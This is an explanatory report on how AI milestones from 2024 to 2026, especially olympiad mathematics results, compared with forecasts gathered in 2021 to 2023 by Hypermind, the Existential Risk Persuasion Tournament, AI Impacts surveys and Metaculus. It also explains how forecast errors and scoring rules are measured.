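# How the AI milestones of 2024 to 2026 compared with forecasts made in 2021 to 2023

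## Who made the forecasts, and what they were asked

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) attaches a date or a probability to something that AI systems cannot yet do. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups collected many such forecasts from professional forecasters, machine-learning researchers and users of a public forecasting website. Many of the events have since happened, so the forecasts can now be checked. Some people use the results to argue that, because AI milestones keep arriving earlier than forecasters expected, forecasts of transformative AI should move earlier too. A milestone here is a specific AI achievement that can be dated, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

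Respectable evidence supports the premise that AI progress outpaced forecasts. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, reported that scores on a set of mathematics problems had risen much faster than predicted in the forecasts he had commissioned the year before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported a similar result from a larger exercise, whose participants underestimated AI progress on three sets of test questions and at the mathematical olympiad. Whether the conclusion about transformative AI follows is harder to say, and depends a good deal on whom the organisers asked, how they worded the questions, and when they asked them.

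The main milestones of the period are these:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| September 2024 | Score above that of doctoral-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| August 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the school-age programming contest |
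| September 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the world finals of the main university programming contest |
| 2025 to 2026 | First results on open problems in research mathematics |

### Where the forecasts come from

The oldest set comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned in 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Steinhardt's announcement, which Eponymous Pickle's *AI Forecasting* (2021) reposted that October, lists six questions. Two were about computing power and who would be using it. The other four were each about a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI systems. The benchmarks were MATH (contest problems with free-form answers), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level), a version of the image-recognition set CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system,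 and Something Something v2 (short videos of actions to recognise). For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution over the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, with more of the money on the later years. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), recalled that the early version of the interface limited how wide a distribution could be. Forecasters who were very uncertain could not always show it, so a score far outside their stated range somewhat overstates how wrong they were.

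The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions on nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and AI. Roughly half of the participants were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The rest were experts in one of the fields or in existential risk generally. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts; an earlier notice, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverses the two numbers. Over four stages, participants registered their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October. The plan, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes it, was for the experts' knowledge and the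 superforecasters' skill to converge on good answers, but mostly they did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

Rewarding such forecasts for accuracy is difficult, because many of the questions run to 2030, 2050 or 2100, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) therefore proposed also rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's judgments, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) had tested the method in a randomized experiment. Forecasters asked to predict other forecasters' judgments did as well as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. In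 the XPT, bonuses went to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted the others' forecasts well. This gave participants some reason to stay near the consensus they expected. The problem matters less for the AI benchmarks than for extinction, because forecasts of the 2024 scores could be checked against actual results.

The XPT's experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the institute's announcement also pointed to the dropout rates, which were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Several participants described the work as a slog. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics and waiting more than a week for replies.

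The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) went to people who build AI systems. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses (17%). The 2023 survey expanded to six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). After a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate, AI Impacts offered everyone $50 to respond, whether or not their forecasts proved accurate. Senior researchers answered less often, and the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with over 1,000 citations participated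 at 69% of the average rate. Grace and colleagues checked whether respondents differed from people who didn't respond and found no large differences. They also acknowledge that their respondents have, as far as anyone knows, no special skill at forecasting.

The large numbers of respondents can be misleading, because no respondent saw the whole questionnaire. In 2023 each person received four of the 39 AI tasks, so the forecast for any one task is based on about 250 answers.

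Metaculus is a website where anyone can sign up and forecast, and its questions stay open for years. The site combines its users' current forecasts into a running median. An individual's median forecast is the date or value that they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below; a group's is the middle answer. Metaculus' *FAQ* says that strong forecasters come from many backgrounds, and it cites Philip Tetlock's work, in which pooled forecasts beat those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Metaculus gives its users scores as feedback. Its forecasters are self-selected, and some questions drew few of them. Because the median changes over time, any Metaculus forecast quoted needs the date on which it was read.

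### Three kinds of question

Every forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it counts as answered. Applying them is called resolving the question. The criteria leave more room for dispute in some kinds of question than in others.

Some questions, including Hypermind's and the XPT's on benchmark scores in 2024 and 2030, concerned a value at a fixed date. The 2023 MATH question used the highest accuracy credibly claimed for any machine-learning system as of 30 June, with a few rules such as a ban on training on the test problems. Such questions are comparatively easy to resolve, but a small difference in publication date can change the answer. Google's Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics and science, scored 50.3% on MATH in a paper published on 30 June 2022, the day the first-year forecasts fell due. If the paper had come out a day later,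 the forecasts would have looked much more accurate, even though AI's abilities would have been the same.

Other questions ask for the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Forecasters answer with a single percentage, and the question resolves as yes or no.

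The remaining kind of question is about when an event will happen. The XPT asked participants for the year an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad, and Metaculus had a question on the same event. People usually have this kind of question in mind when they say a milestone came "early".

On paper the last two kinds are one. Let *T* be the unknown date of the event and *F*(*t*) the probability that *T* falls within *t* years. One can name the years and ask for *F*, or name the probabilities and ask for *t*. The ESPAI does both, each with a random half of its respondents:

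- Fixed years: what is the chance that the event happens within 10, 20 and 50 years?
- Fixed probabilities: in how many years do you reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance?

Either way, each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, which are three points on the curve *F*. Respondents' answers differ with the wording, although someone with a settled view would draw the same curve under both. In 2023 they were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the state in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-years half reached 50% at 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities half reached it at 17. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally. Respondents whom AI Impacts asked about the automation of all *occupations* put the 50% date about 70 years later than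 those asked about all *tasks*, although the two events look nearly the same. With a gap that large, a survey date may not be a belief that the respondents would defend.

To get from a few hundred people to one date, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averages the curves:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

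The published forecast is the year in which this average crosses 50%. That year can be earlier or later than the middle respondent's own 50% year. If a tenth of the respondents think the event will never happen, their curves stay at zero. This delays the forecast, but the average can still reach 50% once the other nine tenths average about 56%.

For the ESPAI's list of tasks, AI Impacts asked in 2022 when each task would be *feasible*, not when somebody would do it. The questionnaire defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. If a laboratory demonstrates a skill in 2025, the task was feasible by 2025 and quite possibly in 2024. If no laboratory has demonstrated it, the task may still be feasible, because perhaps none has tried.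 A demonstration can therefore show that an ESPAI forecast was too late, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a forecast was too early.

The tasks are also harder than their short names suggest. One is to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Another is to come up with and prove theorems fit for the top journals "routinely and autonomously", so a single celebrated proof would not qualify.

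### What the forecasters had already seen

Two OpenAI releases divide the period: the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Mathematics had an earlier dividing point, when the model Minerva raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50%.

Hypermind's forecasters first answered in August and September 2021. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and Steinhardt thought the forecasters were expecting quite a lot of progress. The forecasts for 2023 closed on 14 August 2022, six weeks after Minerva was released.

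The 2022 ESPAI collected responses from 12 June to 3 August 2022. Minerva was released during that period, so only some respondents could have known about the jump, and all of them responded before ChatGPT was released.

No one in the XPT had either, at least not in public form. Half of the initial forecasts had been submitted by sometime in July 2022, and half of the final ones by sometime in October. Steinhardt noticed that the superforecasters' initial forecasts for MATH in 2024 put 95% of the probability below 55%, a score that a published system had nearly reached by then. He reads this as a failure to foresee Minerva, and adds that the experts may have looked better simply because they heard of it in time. The news had spread by the final stage, when one forecaster cited Steinhardt's blog on the first-year Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress again. One participant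 in both contests wrote afterwards that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's result months before the model's release.

The 2023 ESPAI is the only one of these forecasting exercises that took place entirely after the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Its respondents answered in October 2023. Their 50% date for HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, whereas it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Forecasts for nearer tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appear in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. The wider sample is probably not the reason, since respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, the only two venues in the 2022 survey, gave answers much like everyone else's.

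## Matching a forecast to an event and measuring the error

To check one of these forecasts, a judge has to decide which version of it counts, confirm that the event meets the terms of the question, and measure how far off the forecast was before pooling it with others. Reasonable people can disagree at every step, and their choices can determine whether a milestone looks startlingly early or ordinary. In an invented example, a forecaster in mid-2022 gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of happening by mid-2025, a 50% chance by mid-2030 and a 90% chance by mid-2045, and the milestone happens in mid-2025.

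### Choosing the forecast

A test of foresight needs the forecast made years before the event. Answers in the XPT and the surveys have a fixed date, but a Metaculus page shows the latest median first. For instance, the Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI)?* (qumeric, 2022) opened in September 2022, and its page now shows a median of 28 November 2025 and a result of 3 February 2025. The gap of about ten months is the error of the last median, not of the 2022 forecast.

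One alternative is to score the whole history of a forecast. In an analysis of its AI questions, Metaculus took a time-weighted average, so if a forecast stands for one year and its replacement for two, the replacement gets two thirds of the weight. This is fair to people who update promptly, but it is less useful for finding out whether anyone in 2022 expected a 2025 event, because it mixes in forecasts from 2024.

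Another option is to use the forecast that stood when the question closed to new predictions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, did this for forecasts commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus replied that it was a bit unfair to compare the resulting scores with the site's average, because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known. Scores are comparable only if the forecasts were made about equally far ahead.

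The judge also needs to know how the organisers combined individual answers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the median of the participants' medians as the group forecast. This is a single value with no spread, so it can't be used to work out how surprised the group should have been by the result. AI Impacts averages whole curves, so its group forecast does have a spread.

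### Matching the criteria

"AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad" sounds like one event, but its date depends on the terms of the question:

| Term | Reading that gives an earlier date | Reading that gives a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Private systems count | The developer must publish the model |
| Time allowed | No limit | The human contestants' limits |
| Form of the problems | Formal code is acceptable | The same text that contestants receive |
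| Grading | The developer's own announcement is enough | Official or expert graders must agree |
| Sitting | A past contest, taken afterwards | A live contest, or a model built before it |
| Standard | A laboratory could do it | A laboratory has done it |

A question's access condition alone can matter a good deal. In July 2025, Metaculus listed related questions beside *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023). Their medians were 10 January 2026 for a publicly available language model and 21 June 2026 for an open-source AI. Private systems reached a gold-medal score that month, but the open-source question was still unresolved in August.

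Some rules are strict on one condition and lenient on another. The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* required the AI to keep to the contestants' time limits but let it work in formal or informal mathematics. It also required reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund for openly shared mathematical AI, has tougher conditions. To win its grand prize, a model must receive the problems in the same format as the contestants, produce solutions that an expert panel can grade, enter an approved competition and be shared publicly. OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that its AI had achieved gold, as a commenter noted under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. A question that accepts a developer's word could use the announcement as the date of the event,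 but the prize's rules exclude any system that its developer keeps private.

The hardest condition to settle is often whether the AI must compete in a live contest. AI's gold at the programming olympiad is usually dated to August 2025, but Metaculus resolved its question to 3 February of that year. No olympiad takes place in February, so Metaculus must have accepted a result from outside a live contest. Testing a model on past contests risks contamination, meaning that its training data may include the problems or close variants of them.

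This condition also complicated a well-known bet between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano reports that in November 2021 he put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. Christiano's wording required the AI to be built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing at the end of 2025. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, one trader argued that a new model's result on the most recent contest should count if the model had not seen the questions. Christiano replied that he favoured "built before the IMO", partly because nobody would then have to decide whether a developer had fitted the model to the problems.

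A forecast of people's opinions about an event can be mistaken for a forecast of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as the probability that the scenario would happen, and the institute corrected the wording after a critic objected. The two numbers can differ widely. If every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would all put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

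Careful wording reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of questions that Metaculus has had to annul at about 8%. Where the terms remain unclear, the judge should calculate the error for each plausible date and report the range.

### Measuring one error

Call the date of the forecast *t₀*, the median *m* and the date of the event *T*, and let *F* be the forecaster's cumulative probability. Three measures are in common use, with these values in the example:

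$$m-T=5\text{ years},\qquad \frac{T-t_0}{m-t_0}=\frac{3}{8}\approx0.38,\qquad F(T)=0.10$$

The milestone came five years before the median date, after 38% of the time that the forecaster expected it to take. The *outcome percentile* is the share of the forecast's probability that was on dates earlier than the actual date, or on scores lower than the actual score. A low percentile means faster progress than expected if the forecast was of a date, but slower progress if it was of a benchmark score.

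An error in years is the easiest to understand, but five years is a large error on an eight-year forecast and a trivial one on a fifty-year forecast. The ratio of elapsed to forecast time corrects for this, but it ignores how sure the forecaster was. Someone who had put 49% on mid-2025 and 50% on mid-2030 would also get 0.38, even though their forecast was not far wrong. Ratios are also awkward to average. If one milestone takes half the expected time and another takes double, the mean ratio is 1.25, which looks like lateness even though the two errors are equal and opposite. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this.

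The outcome percentile reflects the forecaster's uncertainty, but it favors vague forecasts. Suppose a second forecaster also gave 10% by mid-2025 but put the median at mid-2060. The percentile is still 10, while the error grows to 35 years and the ratio falls to 0.08.

Percentiles early in a forecast also depend heavily on the curve chosen to fit the stated points. If the milestone had happened after one year, straight lines between the points would put it at about the 3rd percentile, while a smooth lognormal curve passing close to them would put it below the 0.5th. The forecaster gave no view on which is right. This affects the ESPAI, where half of the respondents gave probabilities for 10 years ahead and later. For a milestone that arrived within three years, their percentile comes almost entirely from the curve that AI Impacts fitted.

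The choice of criteria affects all these numbers. If the question required a published model, and the first was published in mid-2026, the ratio in the example rises to 0.5 and the percentile to about 18. If the question was only about feasibility, and the laboratory could have built the system in mid-2024, the ratio drops to 0.25.

### Scoring many forecasts

A forecaster is *calibrated* when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see one event in ten arrive by the 10th percentile of their forecast, so one event that early doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad. As Bosse and colleagues point out, each question gives only a single draw from the range of possible outcomes.

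Ten such events are much stronger evidence than one. If they are independent, the chance that a calibrated forecaster sees all ten at or below the 10th percentile is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The chance of seeing at least four of the ten that early is only about 1.3%. Suppose a rival theory holds that forecasters in this field predict events too late, so that 30% of events arrive that early. One early event favours this theory by 3 to 1, which a sceptic can dismiss, but ten favour it by about 59,000 to 1.

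If a single advance in training methods produced all ten milestones, their forecast errors are not independent, and the evidence is closer to one surprise than to ten. The comparison must also include forecasts of events that have not yet happened, because looking only at completed milestones selects the early ones (truncation bias).

The general version of this argument is a test for uniform percentiles. Over many independent questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcome percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed spread and an even one:

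$$D=\max_u\left|\hat G(u)-u\right|$$

Here *Ĝ*(*u*) is the share of outcomes at or below percentile *u*. A single event at the 10th percentile gives *D* = 0.9, and a calibrated forecaster would produce a gap that large one time in five. With ten forecasts, a gap above about 0.41 is significant at the 5% level. Prieto applied the test to the Open Philanthropy questions and found no overall bias, but sorting them by category revealed errors in opposite directions that had cancelled out in the pool. A judge should therefore test each kind of question separately, if there are enough of each.

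For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the standard measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between each probability *pᵢ* and the outcome *oᵢ*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25, and picking probabilities at random earns 0.33 on average. The *log score* looks instead at *q*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and compares it with *b*, the probability under a uniform guess:

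$$L=\log_2\frac{q}{b}$$

Higher is better, and the units are bits of information gained over the uniform guess. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Applied to the invented example, they give very different verdicts depending on the deadline in the question:

| Question: will it happen by... | Forecast | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
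|---|---|---|---|
| mid-2025 | 10% | 0.81 | −2.3 |
| mid-2030 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| mid-2045 | 90% | 0.01 | +0.8 |

Every row uses the same forecast and the same event, but the forecaster looks terrible if the organiser happens to choose a deadline of 2025 and excellent if the organiser chooses 2045. The continuous ranked probability score, which Metaculus uses for dates and quantities, deals with this by averaging the Brier score over every possible deadline. With straight lines between the stated points, the example scores about 0.18 over the 23 years to mid-2045, compared with 0.22 for spreading the probability evenly over those years. The forecast therefore did slightly better than an even spread, although its median was five years late.

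The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the forecaster had given the 2025 deadline 1% instead of 10%, the Brier score would worsen from 0.81 to 0.98, near its limit. The log score would fall from −2.3 to −5.6, and it can fall without limit, so a few overconfident answers can dominate a log-score average. Even a good forecaster will not beat the uniform guess every time. In Mühlbacher's example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice still does worse than a uniform guess on a third of the rolls.

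A poor Brier score does not prove poor calibration. If the right probability for a question is *p*, a forecaster who states it expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches 0.25 for a true coin flip. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore tends to score badly on hard questions. To allow for this, Metaculus assumed that its users' average forecasts on 64 yes-or-no AI questions were exactly right and simulated the outcomes many times. The simulated scores were worse than the real score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the real score was compatible with perfect calibration. A sample of 64 questions is too small to establish much more than that. If the right probability is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by only 0.01 per question on average, and it takes around 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

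### How the wording changes the error

All of this arithmetic assumes that the forecast measures a belief. The 2023 ESPAI gives some reason to doubt that, because the forecast time to HLMI was 34 years when the question fixed the years and 17 when it fixed the probabilities. Respondents were randomly assigned a wording, so a difference between the two groups is an unlikely explanation, and fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. If HLMI arrived in 2040, the forecast from the fixed-probabilities half of respondents would have been right, and HLMI would have taken half as long as the fixed-years half forecast.

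Nobody has fully explained the gap. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about AI consciousness that used the same two wordings, suggests that its respondents may have given earlier dates when the probabilities were fixed because they could not answer "never". In the ESPAI they could type "never", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years, but people are unlikely to think of typing that in a blank box that asks for a number of years. Some respondents also struggled with the task itself, and 196 of them gave impossible answers in which the probability fell as the deadline moved later.

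The larger gap, between forecasts for automating all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations, has also persisted. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents in the analysis gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of automating all occupations by 2098. Grace and colleagues had suggested several possible reasons for the earlier gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question was the only one that followed questions about specific jobs, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last automated. Some people may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question was about feasibility. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the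 accuracy of the forecasts, even when the forecasts are averaged.

Wording distorts comparisons less when both surveys asked the same question. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the HLMI date moved significantly closer between 2022 and 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, one for each wording, was shorter than the previous survey's combined figure of 37 years. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than any of the dates. When a milestone arrives, a judge can likewise calculate the error separately for each wording. If the milestone came earlier than forecast under one wording and on time under the other, the survey can't be used to determine whether researchers' forecasts were too late.

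## Olympiad mathematics

Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good first case for these measures because several of the groups that made forecasts in 2021 and 2022 gave a date or a probability for an AI achieving it. The contest takes place every July. Contestants have 4.5 hours on each of two days to write proofs for three problems, each worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, explained in a preview of that year's contest that gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, so the score needed depends on how well the humans do. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five were needed in the other seven.

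### From silver to a perfect score

In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that two specialised systems had solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof, which writes computer-checkable proofs in the formal language Lean, solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Willison recalled a year later, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that the systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over the others. This result would not have counted as a silver under a forecasting question that held the AI to the contestants' time limits.

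The 2025 results came from large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language for them. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July. Both companies' models solved the same five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. They worked within the time limits and without internet access or other tools. Google had given its model extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems, whereas OpenAI claimed that it had not optimised its model for the IMO. Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs as AlphaProof does, also solved those five problems.

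The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI, which was outside the official process, evaluated its model itself and published the proofs. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the IMO had invited the company to a version of the contest in Lean, which it declined, and had never mentioned a version in ordinary language. Requiring official grading would move the date of the milestone back by only two days, from OpenAI's announcement to Google's.

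In July 2025, the public could not use the OpenAI or Google DeepMind models that had earned gold-medal scores. OpenAI called its model experimental and said that it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, according to the thread that Willison quoted.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), said that their models had scored 42 out of 42. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu alone with the first perfect score, but The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) names both companies. AI developers received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says that no human intervened and that the organisers graded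 the solutions. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) also reports that both results were officially graded. But the companies announced the scores themselves, so a strict judge would want the organisers' confirmation before using them to resolve a forecasting question.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported that four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, all scored 42 when he gave them the 2026 problems. This is much weaker evidence because, as Jurnalul points out, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude did the grading. The test is still of some interest because Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it.

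### What the forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the XPT, which closed in October 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Second-hand accounts put the superforecasters' median year at 2035 and the experts' at 2030. If those accounts are right, the superforecasters' median was about ten years too late and the experts' about five.

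The superforecasters and the experts both forecast the IMO result badly, but the experts put nearly four times as much probability on what happened, a difference of 1.9 bits on the log score. Their Brier scores differ little (0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts). The superforecasters gave the outcome a 2.3% chance, and events that a calibrated forecaster gives that chance happen about once in 43 tries. This one result therefore shows that the superforecasters were wrong about the IMO, but not that they were poorly calibrated in general.

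Christiano gave his 8% and Yudkowsky his 16% or more nearly a year before the XPT closed, and neither figure was much below the experts'. The two men bet only credibility. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano accepted that observers might reasonably update by less, since neither man had thought very carefully about the question. But he had said that an AI gold would lead him to expect transformative AI sooner.

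Before the 2025 contest Christiano set out in detail what would make him concede, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*:

- The developer must have built the AI before 15 July 2025 and must not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- The AI must solve enough problems completely to reach the gold threshold, with no partial credit.
- It must finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours.
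- It may write formal or ordinary proofs, but if it generates many candidates it must choose a single one to submit.
- The developer may grade its own proofs, provided that the grading looks defensible.

He would give a developer the benefit of the doubt about adjustments if it attempted the problems within a week of the contest. Google's result meets these terms, as does OpenAI's if one accepts its grading, so Yudkowsky won. The two men read the deadline differently, but the gold came early enough to satisfy both readings.

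Christiano's second forecast came out better. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and he fixed a rule in advance for choosing that problem. It was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, when AlphaProof failed on problem 3 but solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, and neither Google's model nor OpenAI's solved it.

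In 2021 he first judged gold by 2025 "totally out of reach". He raised his estimate within the week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, although AI had made no progress in the meantime. He thinks he overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that a wish to be consistent then held his final estimate down to 8%. The route to gold that worried him most was a traditional theorem prover that could do geometry, inequalities and certain equations, competing in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. He considers AlphaProof's 2024 result a good match for that. But he also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he did not attribute the whole error to misjudging old exam papers.

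### The open-source question on Metaculus

The longest-running forecast is Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, which opened on 8 March 2021. Its early history is hard to use as a test of foresight because the median may have consisted mostly of old forecasts that people had stopped updating. When Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark became known in mid-2022, a commenter under *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the first Hypermind results, was surprised that the Metaculus date for an IMO gold had hardly moved and wondered whether too few people were forecasting on the site.

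In October 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for an open-source AI winning gold was July 2026, with the middle half of the probability running from March 2025 to October 2028. On 4 July 2025, eleven days before the contest, the median was 21 June 2026. Two private models then reached gold, but by November the median had moved two months later, to 28 August 2026, according to the list of related questions beside qumeric's programming-olympiad question.

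A forecast that requires an open-source model has to allow time for open models to catch up, because the laboratories with the strongest models mostly keep them private. The rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, from which Christiano took his definition, could add further delay, since they required the developer to release the AI before the first day of the contest. A laboratory that released a gold-level model in August would have to wait eleven months for its next chance. Yudkowsky objected to this rule in 2021 as a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because a system could have the ability and still not meet the question's conditions. The 2025 contest was also the fifth to pass without an open-source gold since the question opened, which left one fewer contest in which an early forecast could come true.

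The gap between a Metaculus median and July 2025 therefore doesn't measure the forecast's error. If Das's result for Kimi K3 holds up and open weights count as open source, an open model had reached gold level by July 2026 at the latest, which is the month the median forecast gave in October 2024. That forecast would look accurate by the question's criteria, but about a year late compared with the headlines.

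Metaculus also asked, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* In March 2025 the median forecast was 21 November 2025, and by early July it had moved to 10 January 2026. Only 15 people had forecast by March, so a couple of new forecasters could have moved the median that far.

### The weeks before the 2025 contest

Most of the surprise came before the summer of 2025. Manifold's market on the bet had jumped about 20 percentage points on an early, retracted report of DeepMind's silver and about 30 more when DeepMind confirmed it. On 12 July 2025, three days before the contest, the price was 45%, less than the two jumps combined, which suggests that traders had become less confident over the year. They had some reason for doubt, because no model did well at first on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) held that March, a national contest of similar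 format and difficulty. By July the best publicly available LLMs could solve two of its six problems.

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold by 2025 | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | at least 16% | −1.6 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | −2.6 |
| XPT domain experts | by October 2022 | 8.6% | −2.5 |
| XPT superforecasters | by October 2022 | 2.3% | −4.4 |
| Manifold traders | 12 July 2025 | 45% | −0.2 |

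A forecaster who answered 50% would score zero. The traders had three more years of evidence than anyone else in the table, so their better score doesn't show better foresight. It does show that the gold would have very much surprised someone who still held the XPT's view, but not someone who had followed the field. Not everyone was sceptical at the start. Soon after the market opened, one trader reported having bet the price down from 58% to 40%, although a new play-money market with few participants is a poor guide to what informed people believed.

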